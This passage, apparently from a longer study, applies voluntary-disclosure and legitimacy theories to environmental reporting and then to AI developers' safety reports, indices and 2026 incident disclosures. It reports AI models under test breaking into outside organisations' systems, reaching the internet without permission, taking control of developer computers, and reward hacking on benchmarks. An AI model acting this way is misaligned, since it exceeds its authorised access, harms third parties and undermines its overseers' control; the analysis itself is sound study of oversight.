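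Michelon and her co-authors called restatements a possible "legitimacy tool", since a company that corrects small errors in public looks scrupulous. Researchers could test this by checking the direction and size of the corrections. Restated pollution figures should usually go up if assurers are catching errors that made companies look cleaner, whereas the corrections should be mostly trivial or in the companies' favour if companies are using them to improve their image.

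### Do readers notice?

Two experiments described by Birkey and colleagues suggest that assurance makes reports more believable, but only under certain conditions. Hodge and co-authors (2009) tested Australian business students and found that assurance made a report more credible, but not if the assurance was limited or the assurer was not a top accounting firm. Most assurance is limited, so this is a serious qualification. Pflugrath and co-authors (2011) found a positive effect among financial analysts in Australia, Britain and the United States. The American analysts trusted accountants more than consultants.

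Birkey and colleagues then tested whether assurance affected companies' real reputations. In 2009 and 2010, *Newsweek* scored companies' environmental reputations from a survey of academics, professionals and other environmental experts. The researchers matched these scores with 351 reports from the year before, 65 of which had assurance, mostly from providers other than accountants. Companies with assurance had better reputations after allowing for size, industry, profitability, environmental concerns and the extent of their disclosure. The type of assurer made no difference.

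They also checked whether the benefit was smaller for companies with more environmental concerns or in environmentally sensitive industries, and found no significant difference. This fits legitimacy theory, because it suggests that assurance helps a polluter's image about as much as a clean firm's. But with only 65 assured reports, the test could easily have missed a real difference. Companies that already had good reputations may also have bought assurance to protect those reputations, and the one-year gap between report and survey does little to rule this out, since reputations change slowly.

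Assurance also seems to impress professional raters. Clarkson, Li and colleagues found that firms with assurance were more likely to be included in the Dow Jones Sustainability Index, and even more likely if the assurer had checked more of the report. The index's analysts told them that assurance made the data seem more reliable. However, other researchers have found that the American companies in the index have tended to be worse environmental performers, so inclusion does not show that a company is clean.

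Papoutsi and Sodhi (2020), in *Does disclosure in sustainability reports indicate actual sustainability performance?*, used the same index in a different way. They scored the reports of 331 American, Canadian and European companies on 51 practices, such as reducing waste. These scores helped to predict which companies were in the index and how Bloomberg rated them. They concluded that reports do indicate actual performance. But Birkey and colleagues use Bloomberg's scores to measure how complete a company's reporting is. If Papoutsi and Sodhi used the same scores, part of their result only links how much companies report to how complete their reporting is.

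Investors may respond only to certain assurers. Cho, Michelon and colleagues found no link between assurance and market value among large American firms in a single year. Clarkson, Li and colleagues found, in a much larger international sample, that investors valued a report only if a Big 4 firm had assured it. Casey and Grenier found that when American firms first bought assurance, their cost of capital fell and analysts' forecasts became more accurate. In a simple comparison, the cost of capital fell more for firms that had hired accountants as assurers.

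Investors already rely on the same accounting firms for financial audits, which may explain why they trust those firms' assurance of environmental reports. O'Dwyer and Owen, however, suggested that accountants may rely on their brand name to give an impression of assurance. Big 4 assurance is also expensive, so the companies that buy it may be better managed in ways that investors can see but researchers have not measured.

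### Do investors pay for disclosure?

Most disclosure has no such assurance. Researchers have also asked whether investors value disclosure itself, since clean firms may be worth more regardless of what they disclose, because investors mark down pollution directly. Clarkson's lecture cites a study of electric utilities in which sulphur dioxide emissions cost companies about 16% of their market value. His own study of 29 pulp and paper firms found a 16.6% penalty for heavy polluters.

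Clarkson and three co-authors tested whether disclosure helps explain a firm's market value when toxic releases are held constant. They studied 92 firms in 2003 and 103 in 2006, all in the five most polluting industries, and scored their disclosure with the 95-item index. Their model also included each firm's earnings and book value (roughly what the accounts show as belonging to shareholders).

They also tried to find out why disclosure might matter. A firm is worth more if investors expect it to earn more, or if they think it safer and accept a lower return. The return they require is called the cost of equity capital. A firm that investors expect to earn $10 million a year forever is worth $125 million if they require 8%. It is worth about $143 million if they require only 7%, and $137.5 million if they still require 8% but expect $11 million a year. The results below show how each outcome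 varied with toxic releases and with disclosure:

| Outcome | Toxic releases | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Market value | −5.936 (p = 0.070) | +13.089 (p < 0.001) |
| Cost of equity capital | +0.022 (p = 0.037) | +0.022 (p = 0.121) |
| Average return on assets over the next three years | −0.011 (p = 0.187) | +0.036 (p = 0.018) |
| Average cash flow over the next three years | −0.013 (p = 0.158) | +0.010 (p = 0.277) |

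The rows use different scales, so only their signs and *p*-values are comparable. After controlling for toxic releases, firms that disclosed more were worth more. They also went on to earn a higher return on assets, but their cost of equity capital was not significantly different. Investors therefore seem to have treated disclosure as a sign of future profits, and pollution as a sign of risk.

The result for return on assets supports Clarkson's argument that a voluntary report can show where a company is heading, but the result for cash flow doesn't. But companies with good prospects may be able to afford better reports, and investors may have known about those prospects from other sources.

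Clarkson also describes a study by Plumlee and co-authors (2010), who classified disclosures by American firms in five industries as hard or soft, and as positive, neutral or negative. Some aspects of disclosure quality were associated with higher expected cash flows. Some were associated with a lower cost of equity capital and others with a higher one. Opposite effects would cancel out in a total score, which may be why Clarkson and his co-authors found no significant relation between disclosure and the cost of equity capital.

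Birkey and colleagues doubt that companies report mainly for investors, citing a 2015 study by Cho and co-authors that compared large American industrial companies in the late 1970s with a sample from 2010. Disclosure covered many more topics by 2010, but investors did not value it positively, and the link between disclosure and the pressures that legitimacy theorists emphasise had not changed. The results may differ from Clarkson's because the study counted social as well as environmental disclosure and covered more industries, and investors may care less about environmental disclosure from a furniture maker than from a chemical company.

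Results for carbon disclosure are just as mixed. The review *Carbon performance, carbon disclosure, and economic performance* (Rohani, Jabbour and Abdel-Kader, 2021) cites a study in which investors penalised large American firms that did not disclose their emissions, and another in which Korean firms' share prices fell when they disclosed theirs. In a third study, taking part in the Carbon Disclosure Project did not raise large international companies' share prices until the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty on cutting greenhouse gases, came into force. Investors may care about emissions figures mainly when they expect governments to act on them, which would fit the political cost hypothesis.

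### Favourable newspapers

Rohani and colleagues' own study is about media legitimacy, their term for how favourably newspapers write about a company. They followed 95 large British companies and measured disclosure by the share of sentences about carbon in each company's sustainability report, or in the equivalent part of its annual report. They sorted 1,424 newspaper articles from 2010 to 2014 into good, bad and neutral news, and gave each company a yearly score from −1 to +1. A company with six favourable articles and two unfavourable ones scores 0.375, and one with no coverage scores 0.

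Companies that wrote more about carbon received better press the following year (coefficient 0.80, *p* < 0.01), but companies with lower emissions relative to sales did not. When the researchers replaced the amount of disclosure with a measure of its quality, the relation disappeared. They concluded that the media were somewhat naive, and that voluntary disclosure might reduce companies' incentive to cut emissions.

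The effect is small, though. A company that raised the carbon share of its report from 12% to 22% could expect its press score to rise by 0.08. About 70% of the articles were good news, and journalists may get many of their stories from the companies. If so, a company that publicises its carbon targets will get more favourable articles without anyone having judged its record.

The lack of a link between emissions and press coverage is also weaker evidence than it looks. The highest emissions figure in the sample was about a hundred times the average, and a few such extreme values can hide a relation among the other companies. All 95 companies had also reported their emissions to the Carbon Disclosure Project every year, so the study leaves out firms that did not report, which economists would expect to be the dirtiest.

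Rohani and colleagues add that good press raised companies' return on equity, so disclosure raised it indirectly. They report this indirect effect as significant at the 1% level, although the link from press coverage to returns was significant only at the 10% level. That is odd, because the evidence for a chain of two effects should normally be no stronger than the evidence for its weaker link. Those ten extra percentage points of carbon text would add only about 0.27 points to an average return on equity of 18.5%.

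Milne and Patten's experiment avoids some of these problems because the researchers controlled what investors read about the chemical firms' toxic waste liabilities. Positive disclosures repaired a firm's legitimacy in investors' eyes, but only in some circumstances, and the investors could not look up the company's record.

### Rewarding clean and dirty firms

The two theories disagree more about which firms gain from disclosure than about whether any do. To test which firms gain, researchers need a model in which the value of disclosure can vary with environmental performance, but the valuation model that Clarkson and his co-authors used estimates a single value for all firms.

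In the pulp and paper study, each extra dollar of environmental capital spending was associated with about $2.71 of market value at cleaner companies but only $0.48 at heavy polluters, which was not significantly different from zero. Investors apparently saw the spending as an investment at clean companies and as a cost of obeying the law at dirty ones. The study of Britain's carbon rule suggests something similar for disclosure, since the gain for voluntary reporters shrank as their emissions rose. By contrast, neither the experts in the *Newsweek* survey nor the newspapers seem to have distinguished between clean and dirty companies in this way. Denby's report may therefore help it more with the general public than on the stock market, although these few studies measured performance in different ways.

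Voluntary disclosure theory could still hold if investors rewarded both kinds of firm, because it predicts that most firms that publish gain something. In Verrecchia's model with a disclosure cost of 10, investors pay 10 for a silent firm. Publishing raises the price of a firm worth 90 by 80, and the price of a firm worth 30 by 20. Both gain after paying the cost, but the better firm gains much more. If publishing 50 tonnes raised Marlow's share price as much as publishing 900 raised Denby's, investors would be rewarding publication and ignoring the figures, which would favour legitimacy theory.

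Even then, investors might be right about Denby. Its report could describe a new plant that will cut its releases to 200 tonnes in three years, a reduction that would not yet appear in the register. To test whether investors were right, researchers would have to track the toxic releases of the polluters that investors had rewarded and see whether those releases fell. Later profits would not be enough evidence, because they would rise whether Denby cleaned up or customers merely believed it had.

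## Safety reporting by AI developers

Companies that train large AI models usually test them before release, for instance to see whether a model would help someone make a chemical weapon or break into a computer network. Outsiders mostly learn what the company chooses to publish about those tests, as they would about Marlow's and Denby's pollution if there were no public register. The developers who publish the most may be the most careful, or they may be under the most pressure.

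Researchers have begun to apply the economic theories to AI, though mainly to companies' claims about what their AI can do. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) draws on Verrecchia and Dye to explain exaggerated claims. It argues that AI tools now let companies produce sophisticated accounts of their technology at nearly the same cost, whatever their real abilities, so investors can no longer use these accounts to identify the able ones. The same worry applies to well-written safety policies. Published tests of either theory on developers' safety reports are hard to find, so most of the evidence comes from indices that researchers built for other purposes.

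### What developers publish

AI developers report the tests and risks of the models they release mainly in system cards, sometimes called model cards. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) compares several of them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 covers tests by several outside organisations, biological risks, cyberattacks and deception. Anthropic's card for Claude 4.5 covers similar ground and adds investigations of reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. Both cards are unusually comprehensive. In the same study, the technical categories appeared in more than 90% of 100 model cards, but the categories most important for safety often appeared in fewer than half.

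Some developers also publish a safety framework, which sets out in advance which dangerous abilities the company will look for and what it will do if a model has them. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, counts five such frameworks among nine leading companies. Anthropic's framework provides for risk reports and for outsiders to review them. Developers also publish research on making models safer, and OpenAI and Anthropic regularly describe how they have stopped people from misusing their models.

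A system card can contain hundreds of figures, but most are not hard disclosure in the sense used for environmental reports. A reader can check Denby's 900 tonnes against the Toxics Release Inventory, but to check that a model refused 98% of dangerous requests, the reader would need the requests, which developers seldom publish.

Voluntary disclosure theorists would expect the developers with the safest models to publish the most test results. Legitimacy theorists would expect the developers who face the most criticism to publish the most about safety, including many principles and promises. On the political cost view, developers would report more when lawmakers are considering new rules.

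### Two indices

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose about their main foundation model, a large model on which other products are built. The index, based at Stanford University, has 100 yes-or-no indicators, of which 34 cover the resources that went into the model, 30 cover the model itself, including its risks, and 36 cover its use after release. Seven companies prepared their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six. Companies could respond to their initial scores, and the final scores were almost ten points higher on average. The index therefore partly measures how much effort a company put into taking part.

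The safety index is meant to assess conduct as well as disclosure. In its summer 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. They relied on public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and on a survey that five of the companies answered. Grades run from A+ (4.3) to F (0).

| Company | Transparency index, 2025 | Change since 2024 | Safety index, winter 2025 | Safety index, summer 2026 |
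|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | −5 | C+ | C+ (2.66) |
| Google | 41 | −6 | C | C (2.01) |
| OpenAI | 35 | −14 | C+ | C (2.28) |
| DeepSeek | 32 | Not scored in 2024 | D | F (0.47) |
| Meta | 31 | −29 | D | D+ (1.32) |
| Alibaba | 26 | Not scored in 2024 | D− | D− (0.87) |
| Mistral | 18 | −37 | Not graded | F (0.33) |
| xAI | 14 | Not scored in 2024 | D | F (0.65) |
| Z.ai | Not scored | Not scored | D | D− (0.88) |

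The transparency paper gives conflicting scores for Anthropic and Meta, and the table uses the ones that match the paper's averages. Five more companies appear only in the paper's index, where IBM scored 95, Writer 72, AI21 Labs 66, Amazon 39 and Midjourney 14.

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Some of the fall is due to changes in the index, as 55 of the 100 indicators were new, only nine were unchanged, and the researchers deliberately made several stricter. But companies also became less willing to take part. According to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Stanford CRFM's own summary, 74% of the companies it contacted in 2024 submitted reports, compared with 30% in 2025. In 2024, AI21 Labs published the amount of energy used to train its model, but in 2025 it did not.

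The safety index's grades are easier to compare between editions because it changed less, with 35 of its 37 indicators carried over. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh, in small part because it stopped answering the survey, and answering is one of the 37 indicators.

### Who publishes most

IBM's score of 95 fits voluntary disclosure theory fairly well. Wan and colleagues point out that a business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risk, so it has reason to ask how the developer trained and tested it. IBM advertises its models to such customers by noting that some other models were trained on pirated data. A developer that had used pirated books could not easily disclose its data sources as IBM does. But IBM's model is small and cost about $10 million to build, so while the score shows that IBM is open, it is weak evidence of how a company would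 report on a model that could help with a cyberattack.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the ranking. They belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, but Wan and colleagues know of no evidence that it coordinates their disclosures. They suggest that these companies want to avoid a low score and gain little from a high one. This is consistent with legitimacy theory, since a company that needs only to be acceptable has no reason to disclose more than that requires.

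Developers also choose which topics to report on. In 2025 Anthropic earned every available point for its policies on acceptable use and model behaviour, but none for the properties of its training data or the computing power it used. *Discourse vs emissions* (2025), a study of climate reporting, notes that strong performers may still report selectively in areas where they are weaker. In AI, the gaps probably also reflect copyright lawsuits and a wish to protect technical secrets, which Verrecchia would call proprietary costs.

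Of the companies that declined to take part, one did not regard itself as an AI developer, another thought this type of transparency unsuitable for a company that sells to businesses, and a third said it was too busy. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that refused, and the index does not score them. Contrary to the unravelling argument, these companies suffered very little harm from staying silent, while Meta took part and had its low score published.

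### Do the safest developers publish most?

Eight companies appear in both indices. The rank correlation between their scores in the table is 0.79, on a scale from −1 (opposite orders) to +1 (identical orders). With eight companies, a correlation above about 0.74 is significant at the 5% level, so this looks like good evidence that safer developers disclose more.

The safety index rewards disclosure, as KLD's environmental ratings did. Ten of its 37 indicators concern information sharing, and the graders could judge most of the others only from what companies had published. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies on 30 indicators using only information they had released, and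 acknowledges that companies "control their scores by deciding what information to publish".

A slightly better test uses separate parts of the safety index. The current harms area includes four sets of safety benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) designed by outside researchers, plus items such as privacy, military use and the record of serious incidents. The rank correlation between the nine companies' grades for current harms and for information sharing is 0.82, which is again significant. Among the six companies other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the correlation is only about 0.32, far too low to be significant with so few companies. So the result depends mostly on those three being ahead on both measures. They are also among the best known and best funded, and money may help with both safety and reporting.

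#### No register of dangers

AI safety has nothing like the Toxics Release Inventory, partly because the worst dangers are rare events that have not happened. If one developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and another has a 5% chance, there is an 83% chance that neither will have caused one after three years. Their records would then look the same, although the second developer is five times as dangerous. Toxic waste, by contrast, accumulates every year, so a few years of data are enough to tell Marlow from Denby.

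Independent tests of current models are the nearest substitute. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the start-up Gray Swan ran 17 benchmarks on leading models. On reward hacking, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Anthropic's two best-known models in 4.1%, against 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google did best on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, with attackers compromising its Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time.

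Google ranks near the bottom on reward hacking and at the top on prompt injection, so a researcher's assessment of its safety would depend on the measure chosen. It would also depend on the model, because the two results come from different Google models. The tracker provides little information about how carefully a company decides whether to release a model. It is still better evidence than a company's own figures, because Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests and controls what it publishes.

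Even with a perfect measure, there would be too few companies to reliably detect a correlation. With seven companies, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level. If the safety and disclosure rankings were identical except that the first and fourth companies swapped places, the correlation would be only 0.68. Most correlations in the environmental studies were far smaller.

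Larger risks may also produce longer reports. A developer whose model can find unknown flaws in software has more tests to run and more safeguards to describe. The same difficulty arises with Denby's spills and permits, but here the developer with more to report may also test more carefully.

### Descriptions and results

The transparency index allows a rough comparison of soft and hard disclosure, because it asks for general descriptions and for results separately. The table shows how many of the 13 companies disclosed each kind of information in 2025:

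| Topic | A list or description | Test results | Enough detail to repeat the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | 7 | 12 | 2 |
| Risks | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Safeguards | 8 | 3 | 0 |

AI developers publish results on their models' capabilities far more often than on their risks. Wan and colleagues explain that good results help sell a model, while published risks could expose the company to lawsuits. This matches the amended version of Verrecchia's model, in which bad news costs more to publish than good news. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), which studies what companies in general say about AI risk in their annual reports, found that the volume of disclosure was growing faster than its quality. It suggests liability as one possible reason, along with companies' wish to show regulators and investors that they are aware of the risks.

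AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published risk results when they released their models, and all but AI21 also published evidence of how well their safeguards worked. In 2025, OpenAI and xAI both scored 60% for acceptable use policies and 75% for policies on model behaviour. OpenAI also scored 60% for risks and 80% for safeguards, while xAI scored zero on both measures.

That resembles the 2008 study by Clarkson and colleagues, in which soft items made up a larger share of poor performers' disclosures, although poor performers made no more soft claims than good ones. xAI has also had more than its share of public criticism, so legitimacy theorists would expect it to write more, but it wrote less than nearly every other developer. They could answer that xAI is avoiding attention, but then silence could never be evidence against their theory. If the safety index is right about xAI, its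 reticence fits voluntary disclosure theory better.

### Withdrawn commitments

The clearest retreat has been from several developers' promises to pause work on a model if it came close to a dangerous threshold and their safeguards were not ready. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped these promises. Anthropic replaced a commitment to pause on its own with one to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system that has begun to erode before governments have a lasting replacement.

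The developers presumably argue that a careful company that stops alone lets a careless one take the lead. The graders replied that if every company waits for the others, the condition encourages a race to the bottom. Both may be right, since companies have the most reason to hope that a competitor will keep a promise when keeping it alone would put them at a disadvantage.

The original promise was a weak signal. Thresholds in these frameworks seldom contain numbers, so an outsider could rarely have shown that a company had crossed one, and a careless developer could have made the same promise. The companies deserve slight credit for retreating publicly, because a company that cared only about appearances could have kept the promise on paper and ignored it. RWE reduced its renewable energy target in Germany without a similar explanation.

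OpenAI told the institute that outside testing of its model finished only after a period of broad internal use. The graders criticised this, since a model can do harm before its public release. But OpenAI was the only developer to disclose how its outside tests related to internal use, so the others may have done the same or worse. Readers who mark down only OpenAI give every developer a reason to disclose less, as investors did when they punished the American firms that disclosed their environmental fines.

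### Reports for regulators

Political cost theorists would look at the timing of new reports. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the European Union and several American states. Google's framework now covers the risk of harmful manipulation, which is also in the EU's code of practice for AI. Companies that signed the code scored about 11 points higher on the transparency index than non-signatories. Wan and colleagues doubt that the code caused the difference, because it came out midway through their work. Companies that were already more open may have found it easier to sign.

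Developers also lobby on regulation. The safety index's graders thought OpenAI's public positions were inconsistent because it opposed SB 53, California's AI safety law, and changed positions on Illinois's bill within a month. They described Google as largely uncooperative on policy and Anthropic as generally positive towards regulation. On the political cost view, OpenAI and Google would publish safety reports partly to show that stricter rules are unnecessary. Anthropic may believe in regulation or, like Marlow, expect new rules to cost it less than they cost its rivals.

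The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai have not published safety frameworks, which lowers their grades. But Chinese rules already require companies to register algorithms with the authorities and assess the security of their services before release. If these developers report mainly to regulators, the public sees little of what they report, and an index based on public documents will count them as not reporting.

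Developers themselves give more public-spirited reasons. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, describe Anthropic's reports on misuse of its models as a way to help governments, security teams and rival developers stop similar threats, and to inform policy with real cases. One report covered a surveillance system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards in Mali. Such a report can be sincere and still serve the company, because it presents the use of its model for spying as evidence of the company's vigilance. Allison-Hope and Wallace, who both have professional ties to an organisation that publishes recommendations on AI disclosure, think developers should decide whom each document is for and what decision it should inform.

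Security is another reason to withhold information, since details of how a company protects its model could help someone steal it. This is plausible, but Wan and colleagues found that eight of the 13 companies described their protections in enough detail to earn the point with little or no loss of security. The eight included Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason for not answering other questions.

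### Outside evaluators and auditors

Some developers let outsiders test a model before release. A favourable result could be a signal, like assurance of an environmental report, or it could just make the company look responsible when the outsiders saw very little. Which it is depends on who chooses the evaluator, what the evaluator may examine and whether it may publish bad news.

By those standards, present arrangements look fairly weak. The Future of Life Institute found that almost no company obtains a truly independent review of its safety tests. Google DeepMind and OpenAI pay outside testers, and other companies disclose little about whether their testers are free to publish. One grader wrote that Anthropic had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint". In 2025 only five of the 13 companies in the transparency index named the outside parties they had hired to test for risks,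 which readers need to know to judge how independent the testers were.

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let third-party evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. An embedded evaluator could see how the company decides what to test and whether managers overrule the safety staff, which no system card would reveal. The pledge is a weak signal because a rival could match it the same month at almost no cost. Letting an evaluator publish a finding that delays a profitable release would cost far more, especially for a careless developer, which would expect more such findings.

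A skilled evaluator may find it hard to stay independent of a company if it works there every day and relies on the company for access. Researchers noticed the same trade-off between skill and independence among the consultants who checked sustainability reports. It would help if someone other than the developer paid the evaluator, or if the developer could not end the arrangement after a bad report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for rigorous outside assessment of safety and security practices at the leading AI companies.

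Illinois's SB 315 will make part of this compulsory by requiring independent audits of large AI developers from 2028. The safety index's panel warned that the audits will matter only if the state enforces the rule rigorously and companies don't treat it as a formality. Once audits are compulsory, undergoing one is no longer a signal in itself, but the findings could still distinguish careful companies from careless ones. If Illinois publishes the findings in comparable form, researchers could check whether the developers that volunteered the most in 2025 and 2026 also had the fewest serious failings. Developers would find it harder to improve an auditor's findings by writing a longer report, though they may well spend 2027 fixing whatever they expect the auditors to find.

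## AI developers' disclosures after incidents

A developer has less choice about when to disclose an accident than about when to publish a system card. During 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta acknowledged that models under test had got into the computer systems of real outside organisations. These incidents raise the same questions as an oil spill: what the company at fault published, how soon, who prompted it to publish, and whether its rivals also published more.

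### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. It did not yet know whose agent it was. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists what the intruder had reached, admits that the company was still checking whether customers' data was affected, and mentions a report to law enforcement. The disclosure may also have served the company's commercial interests, because it advised other companies to keep a capable model that they can run on their own machines, which is the kind of model Hugging Face's site distributes.

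OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its own models were responsible, a connection it had made the day before. The announcement's headline described the two companies as partners in addressing the incident. In updates on 28 and 29 July, OpenAI added that its models had also used four accounts on other services. It named the security firm CrowdStrike and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, as its outside advisers. It spoke about the incident at a security conference on 5 August and published a 37-page technical report on 26 August. METR and Redwood published a 91-page analysis the same day, according to Fortune (2026).

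OpenAI's August account was less flattering than its July one. In July, it wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but gave no date. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), a summary of the technical report, dates the alert to 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement and eight days after the break-in began. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which reconstructs the events from the conference talk, OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

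In the summary, OpenAI also admitted that an internal team had seen models reaching the internet without permission in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July had not understood how serious the behaviour was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focused on these missed warnings. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment (the models did not behave as their developer intended) as of security.

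OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period leaves out the warnings in May and the events of 19 July, when the models gained control of some of OpenAI's computers. The narrow scope counts against OpenAI, but the company deserves some credit for publishing what happened outside it.

### Anthropic's three incidents, then four

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began the search on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and had identified three incidents by the next day, the earliest from April. On 27 July it notified the three organisations and Irregular, the outside firm whose test environments were involved, and on 30 July it told the public. Anthropic could reach only two of the organisations,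 and neither had noticed anything. A spokesperson declined to name the organisations, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

Anthropic ended the post by comparing itself with OpenAI. It said it had found its incidents through a "proactive review" and that they were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. But the review began two days after a competitor's disclosure, so "proactive" is a generous description. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, made a similar point in a follow-up letter, adding that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would have caught the incidents.

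On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that an Anthropic model had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's tests.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, reports that the company stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own. For several weeks, it also paused the riskier part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing practice tasks. The tests and most of the training had resumed by the time of the post. Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic was the second leading AI company to reveal a pause in advanced training, after OpenAI's two-week pause.

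Anthropic also says in the post that it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. The figure is precise, but the move was part of an effort that began in April, before Anthropic knew about any of the incidents. Anthropic states this, but a hurried reader could still mistake the move for part of its response. Readers could misread the figures from the 1970s in Exxon's 1990 report in the same way.

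In September Anthropic published a longer assessment and disclosed a fourth incident, from January. Its first search had missed some records, which the company found in August while collecting material for METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts of what its models had done and found no other incident as serious. It also withdrew its earlier claim about the cause, concluding that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. METR agreed to conduct an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks, with access to records from outside the period of the incidents and to employees who may share confidential information. These terms are considerably broader than OpenAI's.

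### Google and the newspaper

On 18 September, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Google's Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems during tests in May. Google confirmed it the same day. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Irregular also ran these tests and said it told all the relevant developers in late July. If Google was among them, it had known for about seven weeks without disclosing the break-ins publicly.

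Google had contacted the affected companies, and Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* adds that it notified authorities. Google saw no need for a public announcement because its safety checks had worked as intended and the model had stopped each time, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). A company could reasonably argue that it need not publicise every near miss, but Google's model had already entered the affected companies' systems, and Anthropic had published a case in which its model also stopped by itself.

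### The Medicare portal

An internal OpenAI model got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. The best record of what followed is almost 100 pages of emails and text messages from the government's files, which a minister gave parliament in November. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) arranged them into a timeline. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August. On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff opened the email the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent it.

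Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the case public in late September. He said OpenAI had taken "way too long", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI said it had spent the time between discovery and notification validating and investigating the facts. It later said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). It had done so with Hugging Face in July, when it published preliminary findings a day after discovering its role.

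OpenAI also had chances to mention the case earlier. Its summary of 26 August doesn't mention the Australian incident, which the company's security team had documented two weeks before. On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour by its models, along with six reports. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, the Australian case did not appear to be among them, probably because OpenAI puts incidents that affect outsiders on a "Slow Track".

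The government also contributed to the delay. A minister admitted that staff checked the inbox only once a day, and the tabled messages show officials worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. Some of the public silence after 10 September may therefore have suited both sides.

### How soon, and who prompted it

| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When the public knew | What prompted disclosure |
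|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July | Hugging Face had announced the break-in on 16 July |
| Anthropic's first three | From April | 24 July | 30 July | OpenAI's announcement |
| Google's three | May | Probably late July | 18 September | A newspaper report |
| OpenAI and Medicare | 18 June | By 12 August | About 24 September | The Australian prime minister announced it |

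OpenAI publicly disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in, which was already news, within a day of learning that it was responsible. In the Australian case, which nobody outside the company had noticed, it took at least four weeks to tell the victim and never made the first public announcement. A general commitment to openness cannot explain both responses, which came in the same summer. Legitimacy theory can, because the threat to OpenAI's reputation was immediate in the Hugging Face case in July and only potential in the Australian case in August. Severity is a competing explanation, since the Hugging Face break-in reached that company's production systems and credentials, while OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen patients' records in Australia.

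Anthropic fits this pattern less well. The organisations it could reach had noticed nothing, yet it published within six days of finding the incidents. Google's case suggests that such incidents could stay secret for weeks, so Anthropic probably had a choice about whether to disclose, though it may have expected the news to come out. Irregular and the affected organisations knew by 27 July, and journalists were presumably asking every developer the same question.

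Other companies published more after OpenAI's announcement. By 10 August an incident monitor had also listed Meta's case (OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026)), though its summary is machine-written. Irregular published its own account, according to Freestone's *AI Security Test Targeted Real Companies After a Naming Error* (2026). Other oil companies also disclosed more after the Exxon Valdez spill, but they had not spilled any oil, whereas Anthropic, Meta and Google had incidents of their own to report. To show that public pressure alone increases disclosure, a researcher would need to find developers that had no such incidents but still expanded their safety reporting. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned at the time that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern".

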